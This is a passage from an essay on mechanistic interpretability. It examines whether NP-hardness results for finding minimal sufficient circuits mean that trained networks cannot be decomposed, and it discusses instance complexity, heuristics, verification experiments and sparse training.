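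A sufficient circuit must also have a total of exactly 10. If it includes the unit that subtracts 10, it needs all the others. If it doesn't, it must contain numbers that add up to 10, which is half the sum of all the positive numbers. Here 4 and 6 work, giving a circuit of five units, counting the input and outputs.

The same design works for any list of whole numbers with an even sum. If the list splits into two groups with equal sums, one group contains at most half of the numbers. So a circuit with at most half of the number units exists exactly when the list can be split this way. Deciding whether it can is a standard NP-complete problem called partition. The network's treewidth is at most 3 however long the list is, because the hidden units connect only to the input and the two outputs.

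These hidden units hardly interact. Povich and Craver call a system an aggregate if its relevant property is a sum of the properties of its parts, and they treat aggregates as the lower limit of mechanistic organisation. The total in this network is such a sum, yet finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard.

Dense interaction doesn't guarantee hardness either. If we apply the CLIQUE construction to a graph in which every pair of vertices is connected by an edge, the treewidth is as high as possible for that number of vertices, but any 20 vertices form a clique, so the smallest circuit is trivial to find.

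The partition example depends on very large numbers. When the numbers are small, a computer can solve the problem quickly by keeping a table of the totals it can reach with each number of units. Trained networks usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so this source of hardness may not matter for them. The table method also extends to any network of fixed low treewidth whose signals are whole numbers of modest size. An algorithm can work through the network piece by piece, recording the fewest units needed for each possible set of signals at the boundary. For these networks, when the input is known, the defender is right that sparse interaction makes the search feasible.

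But ordinary trained networks don't have low treewidth. If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in another layer of 1,000, the treewidth is at least 1,000. Treewidth also ignores the strength of connections. If every pair of Simon's cubicles exchanged a tiny amount of heat, the building would have the highest possible treewidth and still be nearly decomposable. So even with a complete theory of treewidth and circuits, we would not know whether hard networks are integrated in Simon's sense.

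### Parts that nobody can find

A different objection accepts that the hidden circuit exists but denies that this matters. If explanations are for limited beings, to use Wimsatt's phrase, then the system is in practice integrated for investigators who can't find the circuit.

Interpretability researchers have some sympathy with this. Adolfi and colleagues want circuits to be "efficiently queriable", meaning that researchers can readily use them to answer questions and plan interventions, which requires having the circuits first.

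*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) makes a related distinction about proofs. Suppose that some even number of a thousand digits is not the sum of two primes, contrary to Goldbach's conjecture. One could prove this by showing, for every smaller prime, that the number minus that prime is not prime. This proof would be a reason of sorts, but not a good one, because it would have far more steps than the universe has atoms. The paper therefore proposes a weaker version of Gowers's principle, on which an apparently outrageous coincidence has a "reasonably efficient" proof.

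By this standard the planted clique is a good reason, because quickly checking its 190 edges proves that the graph contains a clique of 20, however hard it was to find. A circuit can likewise be easy to use even if it is hard to find. If somebody found the smallest circuit by luck, every other researcher could check it and work with it from then on, which could never happen in a network without one. The objection is right about what researchers understand now, but a network with a hard-to-find circuit is still different from a network with none.

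Povich and Craver would classify the difficulty as epistemic emergence, which comes from limits on what we know or can represent, not from a gap in the world's causal structure. Even a limit that no feasible procedure can overcome would be epistemic, because it concerns what investigators can find out.

Agents with the same limited computing power can still differ in what they already know. Someone who planted a clique in a large graph can point to the small circuit in the resulting network, but someone else with the same computers and complete access to the weights may have no feasible way to find it. Public-key cryptography depends on differences of this kind, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* builds an encryption scheme from planted cliques and a second hard problem. An auditor who treated the network as integrated because they couldn't feasibly find the circuit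 would be wrong about what its builder could do with it.

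## Is it different from a temporary failure of method?

On the method-limit reading, researchers have not found a network's parts yet, but a better method might. On the intractability reading, no such method is coming. The case for this stronger claim usually starts from the hardness proofs and reaches a particular trained network like this:

1. To decompose the network, someone has to answer a certain query, such as "which circuit of at most k units reproduces the network's output?"
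2. That query is NP-hard.
3. P ≠ NP.
4. The network is one of the hard instances of the query.
5. So no future method will feasibly decompose the network.

The theorems of Adolfi and colleagues support only premise 2. Premise 1 depends on what one accepts as a decomposition, and it fails if a weaker query would work equally well. Premise 3 is a conjecture, though most specialists believe it. Premise 4 applies the general argument about networks to this one, and it needs separate support.

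Without premise 4, the argument shows only that no feasible method answers the query correctly for every network. It is easy to mistake that for step 5. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham wrote in the abstract of *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) that basic circuit queries are "already infeasibly demanding to answer even approximately", which a reader could take as a statement about the networks people use. They are more careful in their 2025 paper, where they call many queries intractable "in the general case" and add that this should not paralyse efforts to interpret networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites that paper for the claim that circuit discovery is intractable "in its naive form", which leaves open the possibility that less naive methods are feasible.

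### A hard problem and its instances

NP-hardness applies only to problems with infinitely many instances, not to a single network, because a trivial program that prints that network's circuit is both fast and correct.

The same trick works for any finite collection. People will only ever train finitely many networks, so there is a program that contains a table of them all, with the smallest sufficient circuit for each, and quickly looks up the correct answer. This is consistent with P ≠ NP, because the program is useless for the infinitely many networks outside its table. The program exists in the same sense as the next prime after the largest known one, although nobody could write it without first finding all the circuits.

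A "hard instance" therefore can't be an instance that no fast program answers. *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) discusses an earlier attempt at a definition, the complexity core. This is an infinite set of instances on which every correct program exceeds any given polynomial time limit, with finitely many exceptions that may differ between programs. Every decidable problem outside P has a core. But because the definition allows exceptions, a core remains a core if we add or remove one network. We could add a network with a single hidden unit, so we can't infer anything about an individual network from its being in a core.

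### How long the program has to be

Ko and colleagues solve this problem by counting the length of a program as well as its running time. For a given yes-or-no problem and time limit, they consider the programs that keep to the limit on every input and never give a wrong answer, though they may answer "don't know". The instance complexity of an instance is the length of the shortest such program that gives a definite answer on it.

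A program can always store a description of one instance with its answer, and output "don't know" for every other instance. Instance complexity is therefore never much greater than the length of the shortest description of the instance that a program can quickly unpack. If the two are close, no fast and reliable program that solves the instance is much shorter than one that stores the answer, and Ko and colleagues call the instance intrinsically hard.

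This gives premise 4 a definite meaning, but the known results are too weak to establish it. If P ≠ NP, then for any NP-hard problem, any polynomial time limit and any constant c, infinitely many instances have an instance complexity greater than c times the logarithm of their length. Each random 1,000-vertex graph in the planted-clique example takes 499,500 bits to write down, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 19. If c is 10, the bound is about 190 bits, or 24 characters of text. Any real interpretability tool is far longer, so the bound would not rule it out even if the theorem applied to that graph.

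The measure also fits the intractability reading badly, because under that reading the network has a small circuit. In the network with the planted clique, a program can store the clique's 20 vertices, check whether the corresponding circuit reproduces the output, and return "yes" if it does and "don't know" otherwise. That program is never wrong, and the list adds only 200 bits to a fixed amount of code, while storing the whole graph would take about half a million bits. In general, a list of a circuit's units is enough to answer the query about a network that contains it, so the highest instance complexities belong to networks with no small circuit, where the ontological reading is true.

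One could instead compare the program's length with the length of the answer. If every fast and reliable program that recognised the network had to be about as long as the list of the circuit's units, in a sense nobody could find the circuit without already having it. This comes close to what people mean by calling a single network intractable. But changing the programming language can change instance complexity by up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter for infinitely many instances of growing length, but it does for one network, since a language could have a one-letter command that prints that network's circuit. Ko and colleagues also suspect that no program can compute instance complexity, though they leave the question open.

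Stronger theorems exist for harder problems. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) proves that the hardest problems solvable in exponential time have exponentially many instances whose complexity is close to the maximum. *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* (Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan) shows that almost every problem in exponential time has close to maximum complexity on almost every instance. Circuit queries are not known to be among these problems. A result about almost every problem allows exceptions, and the local queries might be much easier than the hardest problems in exponential time.

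A result in the other direction shows that a problem can be unsolvable as a whole without having any intrinsically hard instances. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, constructs a problem that no program solves in general, even with unlimited time. Yet for each instance there is a reliable program whose length is only about the logarithm of the length of the instance's shortest description.

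### Networks that training typically produces

Premise 4 might instead mean that the network comes from a source that usually produces networks that are hard to decompose. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its inputs and allows a heuristic to give wrong answers, as long as the inputs on which it errs have a small enough total probability. The planted-clique conjecture is a claim of this kind about networks built from random graphs.

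For trained networks, the distribution would have to come from a training recipe, which specifies an architecture, a source of data, a way to draw the random starting weights and a number of steps. The distribution would have to cover networks of unlimited size, because average-case hardness is also about how the computation required grows with size. Someone would then have to prove that every feasible method fails on a substantial share of the networks the recipe produces. The reduction from CLIQUE doesn't help, since all its weights are set by hand and nobody knows how to produce such weights through ordinary training. Adolfi and colleagues leave average-case analysis to future work, and suggest that studies of learned weights could supply plausible assumptions for it.

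Even a proof of average-case hardness would not establish step 5. It would show that each feasible method fails on many networks, but not that there are many networks on which every feasible method fails. The difference matters less if researchers choose a general-purpose method before anyone trains the network, because we could then expect its chance of failing on that network to be about the same as its failure rate across the whole distribution. But step 5 also covers methods that researchers invent after studying the network, which can exploit anything unusual the researchers notice about it.

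### Cost at a particular size

An engineer would probably want to know how many steps the search takes for a particular network, which NP-hardness doesn't determine. To adapt Aaronson's example, if the best general method needed 1.00000001ⁿ steps per unit for a network of n units, its running time would be exponential, which is consistent with P ≠ NP. Yet a network with a billion units would need only about 22,000 steps per unit.

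To show that networks of a given size cannot feasibly be decomposed, someone would have to prove that every method needs an enormous number of steps at that size. Theorists are very far from such proofs. For specific problems in NP, the best general lower bounds on the number of logic gates needed are only a few times the length of the input, and a computer performs that many operations almost instantly.

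People therefore estimate how much computation decomposition would take from the best method they know, as they do with factoring. Such an estimate may be good enough to base decisions on, but a better method would lower it, so it supports only the view that the limit lies in current methods.

### Hard problems that computers solve every day

People regularly solve large instances of NP-hard problems. One such problem is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true, and researchers can translate any local circuit query into it. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reports that engineers used satisfiability solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to explain why circuits should be different.

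One difference is size. Writing the multiplication of two 32-bit numbers as a formula takes thousands of clauses, so a direct translation of a network with a hundred million weights would have hundreds of billions. But this is an obstacle for present solvers, and a more compact translation might reduce it.

Adolfi and colleagues' more principled reply is that people often underestimate the limits on heuristics for intractable problems. They support this with their result on the three probabilistic kinds of approximation. Their proof relies on the reasoning in *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022), a study of robot teams by Wareham, one of Adolfi's co-authors. That reasoning assumes some combination of P ≠ NP and P = BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve using coin tosses, giving the right answer with high probability on every input.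 If P = BPP, coin tosses never make an infeasible problem feasible.

In two of the three kinds, the probability comes from the program's coin tosses, not from the choice of network. A procedure that is "right with high probability" must be so on every network, including the most contrived. If it solved an NP-hard query, the query would be in BPP, and P = BPP would then imply P = NP. The same argument applies to procedures that are always right and usually fast, because one can stop a run that takes too long and guess the answer. Neither kind includes a procedure that works on ordinary networks and fails on contrived ones.

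The remaining kind is a fast procedure without coin tosses that errs on a small number of inputs of each length n. Hemaspaandra and Williams explain that if such a procedure existed for an NP-hard problem and its number of errors was bounded by a polynomial in n, P would equal NP. If the number of errors exceeded every polynomial but stayed below 2 to the power of any fixed root of n, the polynomial hierarchy would still collapse, which most specialists think very unlikely.

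Suppose each network's description is 1,000 bits long. There are then about 10³⁰¹ possible descriptions, and a limit of n³ errors allows only a billion mistakes. The result doesn't rule out a method that is right about every network anyone will ever train and wrong about all the others, because that method would make far more than a billion mistakes. And a method that stayed within the limit could still make all its mistakes on trained networks.

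Hemaspaandra and Williams also show that an NP-hard problem can be easy on almost all its inputs. Any NP-hard problem stays NP-hard if its inputs are padded, with 10,002 ones added after every 100-bit input and longer inputs padded in proportion to their squares. But only about 10³⁰ of the roughly 10³⁰⁴¹ strings that are 10,102 bits long have the right padding, and a program that always answers "no" is right about all the others.

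The result on approximation therefore doesn't cover a restricted class such as trained networks. Wareham acknowledges this limit in his own study, writing that "in general" was "not mere rhetoric" because the problems may or may not become tractable under additional restrictions, and each case needs its own analysis. He describes his results as interim guidelines about where to look for tractable cases.

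### What makes a large formula easy

Solvers have not overcome the worst case. According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas, so industrial formulas must have some special structure. One possibility is a small backdoor, a set of variables that, once assigned values, let a fast routine settle the rest of the formula. In a formula with 100,000 variables and a backdoor of 20, a solver that finds the backdoor has to try only about a million settings. Experimenters have found small backdoors in many practical formulas, but random formulas nearly always lack them for certain natural routines.

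Another possibility is that industrial formulas are highly compressible. Engineers build chips from repeated modules, so a short program can often produce any piece of the formula on request. But compressibility alone doesn't make a formula easy to solve. A formula stating that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes, with no sharing, is very repetitive and obviously false. Yet standard solvers take exponential time on such formulas unless they include techniques for exploiting symmetry. So a solver can fail simply because it is the wrong tool.

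Trained networks might have helpful structure too, but the reasons for expecting it in chips don't automatically apply to them. Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that backdoors may come from the way people design complex systems, and nobody designs a network's weights. A short training script generates the weights from the data, but it has to complete the whole run to produce any one of them, so this form of compression doesn't let a solver read off one piece at a time.

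*MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find circuits by removing connections from a network. After training on twelve behaviours, it found faithful circuits for others without a new search for each, which suggests that circuits for different behaviours share regularities that a method can learn. But a faithful circuit may not be the smallest one, so the agent's success does not show that networks are easy instances of the NP-hard query.

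### Some quantity that stays small

The size of a backdoor is a parameter in the sense of parameterized complexity. The computation needed to solve a formula grows exponentially with the size of its backdoor but only modestly with the size of the rest of the formula. Circuit queries might have a similar parameter that is small in trained networks.

A defender of premise 4 can reply that the obvious candidates, such as depth and circuit size, have already failed. This is a serious reply, since many people would have expected shallow networks or small circuits to be easy. But the proofs cover only a few of the unlimited number of features one could try.

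For example, the parameter could be the number of hidden units that are active on the input in question. Suppose 20 hidden units are active and all the others output 0. The 20 active units, with the input and output units, form a sufficient circuit because the inactive ones contribute nothing. A computer can test every subset of those 20 and find the smallest sufficient circuit among them. It might still miss a smaller circuit that uses an inactive unit, because some units are inactive only because another unit suppresses them, and they become active when a circuit leaves that other unit out. The parameter also has to be small in absolute terms. If 1% of a million hidden units are active, a computer would have to test every subset of 10,000 units, which is far too many.

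Adolfi and colleagues recommend that experimenters look for regularities in real networks and that theorists work out whether those regularities make the search for circuits feasible. If one did, premise 4 would be false for the networks that have it, but the NP-hardness theorem would still be true.

### The training record as a guide

Training is a feasible process, and it produces whatever structure a trained network has. One might therefore expect another feasible process to find that structure.

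But making something can be much easier than finding it afterwards, as with planted cliques and products of large primes. Hemaspaandra and Williams say that formulas encoding the factoring of such products are still hard for solvers. Whoever plants the clique or multiplies the primes can keep a record of the solution, however. A laboratory that trains a network can similarly keep the code, the data, the random starting weights and copies of the network saved during training.

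Researchers with this training record face a different problem from the one in the proofs, where an instance contains only a network, an input and a size limit. The record doesn't always help. A training run could start from weights that encode a CLIQUE puzzle and last for zero steps, and its record would reveal nothing new. But that example is contrived, since real runs start from random weights and make many changes. If we exclude such cases, the hardness proof no longer applies, and it is an open question whether the record makes the search feasible.

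The record also differs from a list of planted vertices, because nobody chose a circuit during training. It contains the history of every weight but does not indicate which units belong together. Researchers might use it to follow a circuit through time. Suppose they have found a sufficient circuit of 200 units in an early copy of a network with 10,000 units. If the circuit in the next copy differs by one unit, they need to test only 200 × 9,800 swaps, or about two million. They could repeat this for each saved copy until the end of training.

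To begin, the researchers need a copy that already performs the behaviour and in which they can find a small circuit. The smallest circuit may also change abruptly. If one circuit stays at 200 units while a completely different one shrinks from 201 to 199, the second becomes the smallest, and no single swap turns the first into the second. The researchers would still have a circuit only one unit larger than the minimum, which would probably satisfy them.

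Training also provides a precedent for doubting premise 4. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples, yet people have since trained networks with billions of weights. A defender of premise 4 can reply that these people solved a different problem, because they used far more units than the minimum and accepted a low error rather than the lowest possible one. Their success therefore does not show that the original problem is easy on real data, and a researcher who insists on the smallest circuit can't make the same changes.

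### Why start from the worst case?

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that so little is known about the problems interpretability will face. It shows which queries researchers can answer without further assumptions. This is a good reason to use it when looking for methods, because a method that works on all networks works on trained ones. Negative results don't necessarily carry over to trained networks, since a method can fail on some networks and still work on every trained one.

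They also say that experimental results suggest worst-case analysis captures "a lower bound on real-world complexity". Worst-case analysis normally gives an upper bound, because the hardest instance of a given size needs at least as much computation as any other. Treating it as a lower bound assumes, as premise 4 does, that trained networks are as hard as the ones in the proofs. Only experiments on trained networks can settle whether they are. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a "benevolent" structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

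### What a proof can rule out

However many tools fail to find a network's parts, a later one may still succeed. A proof that the problem is NP-hard rules out any fast method that works on every network, provided that P ≠ NP. If a company announced a program that quickly finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network, we could reject the claim without running the program. Adolfi and colleagues reason similarly about a well-known automated tool that removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Because the tool runs in polynomial time, they consider it unlikely to solve the hard queries. This inference is sound for networks in general, but we can't use it to identify the networks on which the tool fails.

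In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no ruler-and-compass construction trisects every angle. Some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect, but his argument also shows that a 60° angle cannot be trisected this way. The NP-hardness proofs do not identify any particular network that cannot be decomposed. They can justify giving up the search for a method that works on every network, but a method that exploits a particular network's structure may still find its parts.

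## Weaker questions that can be answered

The NP-hardness proofs concern particular queries, such as finding a sufficient circuit of at most k units. A researcher who can't answer such a query could ask an easier one, since explaining a network may not require finding its smallest sufficient circuit. On this view, the intractability comes from a badly chosen query.

Asking an easier question is a good reply to intractability if the answer still reveals the network's parts. Adolfi and colleagues propose one candidate, which is to drop the size limit and look for a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with one known unit whose removal breaks it.

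### Finding one breaking point

Put the network's units in a list and imagine deleting them in order. With no units deleted, the circuit is the whole network, which is faithful. With every unit deleted, nothing is left to produce the right output. So at some point, deleting one more unit must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Binary search finds such a point without testing every stage:

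1. Place a lower mark at zero deletions and an upper mark at n deletions, where n is the number of units.
2. Delete the units up to the midpoint between the marks, and test the circuit that remains.
3. If it is faithful, move the lower mark to the midpoint. If not, move the upper mark there.
4. Repeat until the marks are next to each other. Return the circuit at the lower mark, with the next unit on the list as its breaking point.

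The six-unit XOR network shows how this works. In that network, v₁ alone gives the right answer, x₂, while v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅ and v₆ does nothing. Suppose we delete the units in reverse order, starting with v₆:

| Units deleted | Units left | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v₁ to v₆ | x₂ | Yes |
| 1 | v₁ to v₅ | x₂ | Yes |
| 2 | v₁ to v₄ | x₁ | No |
| 3 | v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | Yes |
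| 4 | v₁, v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | No |
| 5 | v₁ | x₂ | Yes |
| 6 | None | 0 | No |

The search first tests three deletions and gets a faithful circuit, so the lower mark moves to 3. It then tests four deletions, the midpoint of 3 and 6 rounded down, and the resulting circuit is not faithful, so the upper mark moves to 4. The marks are now adjacent, so the search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point, after two tests.

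Each test halves the distance between the marks, so the search needs about log₂ n tests, or ten for 1,000 units and twenty for a million. When the test concerns one known input, the whole search takes roughly n log n steps, according to the *Appendix* (2025) to Adolfi and colleagues' paper.

But v₃ is a breaking point only because it cancels v₂, and a circuit without either would work just as well. The result also depends on the order of the list. If we start deleting from v₁ instead, the search tries deleting three units, then one, and both attempts fail. It therefore returns the entire network, with v₁ as the breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the weights and the gradients (which measure how much a small change in each unit would affect the output) to steer the search towards smaller circuits. For example, one could start by deleting the units that seem least important.

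### Removing units one at a time

Hadad and colleagues compare binary search with slower procedures that aim for stronger kinds of minimality. Their greedy procedure goes through the list once, using n tests, and removes each unit if the circuit stays faithful without it. In the six-unit network it removes only v₆, whatever the order of the list, leaving a circuit of five units.

A single pass can also keep a unit that later becomes unnecessary. Suppose unit c alone produces the correct output, unit b would add an error to it, and unit a suppresses b. If the procedure tests a first, it keeps a, because without a, b would add its error. It then removes b, which leaves a with nothing to suppress. The exhaustive version of the greedy procedure makes another pass and removes a. It stops only when a full pass removes nothing, so its result is always locally minimal, meaning that no single unit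 can be removed. If each pass removes just one unit, the procedure needs n + (n − 1) + … + 1 tests, or about 500,000 for 1,000 units.

In the six-unit network, even a second pass over v₁ to v₅ removes nothing, although four of the five units are superfluous.

These failures cannot occur when the test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If removing a unit made the circuit unfaithful when the procedure tested it, removing that unit from the smaller final circuit would too. One greedy pass therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit after n tests, though each test might be infeasible.

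### Small sets that block every circuit

Hadad and colleagues also give a procedure that can find the smallest circuit. It looks for blocking sets, which are sets of units that overlap with every faithful circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call these necessary circuits. With a monotonic test, blocking sets are easy to recognise, because a set is blocking if removing it from the full network leaves an unfaithful circuit.

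Every faithful circuit overlaps with every blocking set, by definition. If the test is monotonic, any circuit that overlaps with every blocking set is also faithful, because otherwise the units outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. Finding the smallest faithful circuit therefore means finding the smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set, which is the hitting set problem.

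For example, a smoke alarm might have four units, where unit a sounds the bell, b and c each detect smoke, and d does nothing. A circuit is faithful if it includes a and at least one detector. The procedure first removes one unit at a time and finds that only {a} is blocking. The smallest set that overlaps with it is {a}, which fails the test because it has no detector. The procedure then removes each pair that doesn't include a and finds that {b, c} is blocking. A smallest set that overlaps with both blocking sets is {a, b}, which passes the test, so no faithful circuit is smaller.

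Large networks may have an enormous number of blocking sets, and the hitting set problem is NP-complete. Hadad and colleagues use solvers that often handle this problem well in practice, and they limit the size of the blocking sets they look for. An incomplete search still gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit must overlap with each blocking set found, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does.

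A lower bound above the agreed size limit establishes the ontological reading, as the indispensable checking units did for the form checker.

All of this depends on monotonicity. In the six-unit network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output, so the procedure would treat each of them as a blocking set. It would then return all five as the smallest circuit, even though v₁ alone is enough.

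Hadad and colleagues prove that their strictest test is monotonic if the network's activations are "closed under concatenation". This means that if some units take certain values on one input and other units take certain values on another, a single input exists that produces both sets of values. Ordinary layered networks do not meet this condition. The first hidden layer's values determine the second's, so no input can produce the first layer's values from one image and different second-layer values from another. The theorem therefore does not show that the test is monotonic for the networks in their experiments, though it might still be in practice.

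### What a single check costs

These procedures are fast only if each test is fast. Testing a circuit on one image takes one run, but an image has far too many slight variations to run the circuit on each. Hadad and colleagues instead feed the same input to the network and the circuit side by side, and use a program called a verifier to prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ across all these variations. Exact verification is NP-hard for networks of this kind.

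Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, is one of the strongest available. It calculates bounds on the outputs, and if these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. They allowed 45 seconds of splitting per check. The greedy procedure removes a component only when the verifier proves that the circuit does not need it, so a check that runs out of time may leave an unnecessary component in place.

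They tested the four image networks mentioned earlier. The digit network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 units add up to 34, although the paper also gives the total as 31. In the other three networks, the components were filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. They ran at least 100 searches per network, each using three images. Both methods used the greedy procedure, but the sampling method tested only on the search's three images, while the certified method used the verifier.

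| Network | Components | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

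Circuit sizes are averages. Sampling took less than a third of a second on average, and every certified circuit passed. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier was inconclusive on the sampled circuit.

The certified method needed a few extra components to remove a serious weakness, but its guarantee covers only tiny changes to the images. When the guarantee covers larger changes, the circuit becomes almost the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by five times as much, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 units. In the runway network, doubling the permitted change raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

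The low pass rates also depend on what counts as agreement. In the main digit experiment, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within two points of the network's. When a circuit only had to preserve half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, the sampled circuits averaged 5.2 units and 73% of them passed. A researcher who cares only about the network's final answer would find sampling much more reliable than it appears in the table.

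In a second experiment, the verifier let the components outside the circuit take any values they would have on slightly altered versions of the image, instead of setting them to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test. The certified searches took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. The percentages for the object network exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

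The certified digit circuits in this experiment were smaller than the others, at 17 units rather than 19 or 20. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the components outside the circuit keep values close to their normal ones, they still contribute much of what they usually do. Halving the range of alterations reduced the circuits to 11.3 units. With no alterations, even an empty circuit would pass, because the rest of the network would work as usual.

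In their last experiment, Hadad and colleagues compared binary search, the greedy procedure and the blocking-set procedure on 50 images of digits, using a test that combined both kinds of guarantee. They looked for blocking sets of up to three units, which took thousands of checks per image. Binary search was fastest but gave the largest circuits. The greedy procedure took longer and found smaller circuits, some of which matched the lower bound from the blocking sets. No circuit was smaller than its bound, as expected if the test were monotonic for this network.

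### Why shortcuts find something

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of existing heuristics. Their example is the automated tool that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, which removes components one at a time. Adolfi and colleagues don't expect it to solve the NP-hard queries, but they argue that it sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with minimal ones.

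This would explain why the resulting circuits often contain unnecessary units. Quasi-minimality requires only one breaking point, and removing units one at a time leaves pairs such as v₂ and v₃ in place. It would also explain why results vary with the task and the tool's settings, since even the order of the list can determine whether binary search returns three units or six.

Quasi-minimality is weaker as an explanation of why the tools succeed. Even a whole network can be quasi-minimal, so a tool could return a quasi-minimal circuit from which researchers learn nothing. A heuristic that returns a small circuit researchers can interpret has done much better than quasi-minimality requires, probably because of something about the trained network.

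Adolfi and colleagues also attribute poor global faithfulness to quasi-minimality, saying that algorithms of this kind cannot achieve global coverage. Their own results leave open whether finding a globally faithful quasi-minimal circuit is feasible. The experiments of Hadad and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for failures close to the tested images. When they kept the same greedy procedure and changed only the test, every circuit passed. The sampled circuits had failed because three images were too few to test them on.

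### Does a breaking point make a part?

A quasi-minimal circuit does not count as a decomposition. Binary search finds one in every network for which the empty circuit fails, including any for which the integration verdict is correct, so finding one is no evidence that a network has parts. A breaking point also need not be a component with a task, as v₃ shows.

An engineer gets a set of units that is enough for the behaviour, and one place to disrupt it. The disruption may work only when the circuit runs on its own. In the smoke alarm, b is a breaking point of the circuit {a, b}, but removing b from the full alarm changes nothing, because c still detects smoke.

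Local minimality and subset-minimality are more informative, because they mean that every unit left in the circuit makes a difference within it. But they don't limit the circuit's size, as the form checker shows.

If researchers have agreed on a size limit, they only need to know whether a faithful circuit fits within it, not what the smallest one is. Suppose the limit is 50 units. If a greedy search finds a faithful circuit of 40, the answer is yes. If the search returns 80 units and the blocking sets prove that at least 60 are necessary, the answer is no. Intractability remains a possible explanation for a failed search only when the smallest circuit found exceeds the limit and the best lower bound does not.

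The reply is right that researchers often don't need to solve the hard query. If a feasible method happens to find a small enough circuit, the question is settled for that network. But researchers still have to work out what the circuit's units do, since a list of units is at most localization.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also keep the question and change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

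For that task, they found a circuit small enough to follow by hand. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. This is decomposition as well as localization, since each part has a function and the functions together explain the behaviour.

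Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the researchers found in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. They found the circuits in both kinds of model by pruning with an optimisation method that doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, so the comparison covers only the circuits that pruning found. Sparse training may create small circuits that dense models lack, or dense models may have equally small circuits that pruning missed, in which case sparse training makes such circuits easier to find.

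Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many.

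A developer who needs an interpretable model for a narrow task might accept that drawback. But success with a sparse model doesn't show that an existing dense model has parts, because two networks can give the same answers in different ways.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside translations, called bridges, that convert its activations at each layer into those of the dense model and back. In early experiments, they changed an interpretable unit in the sparse model, translated the change, and saw the expected kind of effect in the dense model. If this method became reliable, it would provide evidence about the dense model itself. The parts it revealed would probably be patterns spread over many of the dense model's units, which a search for a small subset of those units could miss.

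## What trained networks show so far

A failed search looks the same on all three readings, but a set of experiments can sometimes tell them apart.

### What each reading predicts

If the usual methods find no faithful circuit within the agreed size limit in a large trained network, researchers could train smaller networks on the same task and search them exhaustively, or measure how long an exact search takes as the networks grow. They could also test the usual methods on networks with a circuit built in, and see whether newer methods do better.

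| Experiment | Ontological reading | Method-limit reading | Intractability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of small versions | Finds no circuit within the limit | May find circuits that the usual methods missed | Finds circuits within the limit |
| Time an exact search takes as networks grow | No prediction | May grow slowly, given the right method | Grows explosively for every method |
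| Usual methods on networks with a built-in circuit | Succeed | Often fail, even on small networks | Succeed on small networks and fail on large ones |
| Newer methods on the original network | Never get within the limit | May get closer, and eventually within the limit | Never get within the limit |

None of these results would be conclusive. An exhaustive search of a small network gives only indirect evidence about a large one, because the two may be organised differently. If a newer method decomposes the large network, however, the ontological and intractability readings are both false of that network.

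### A chip that standard methods failed to decompose

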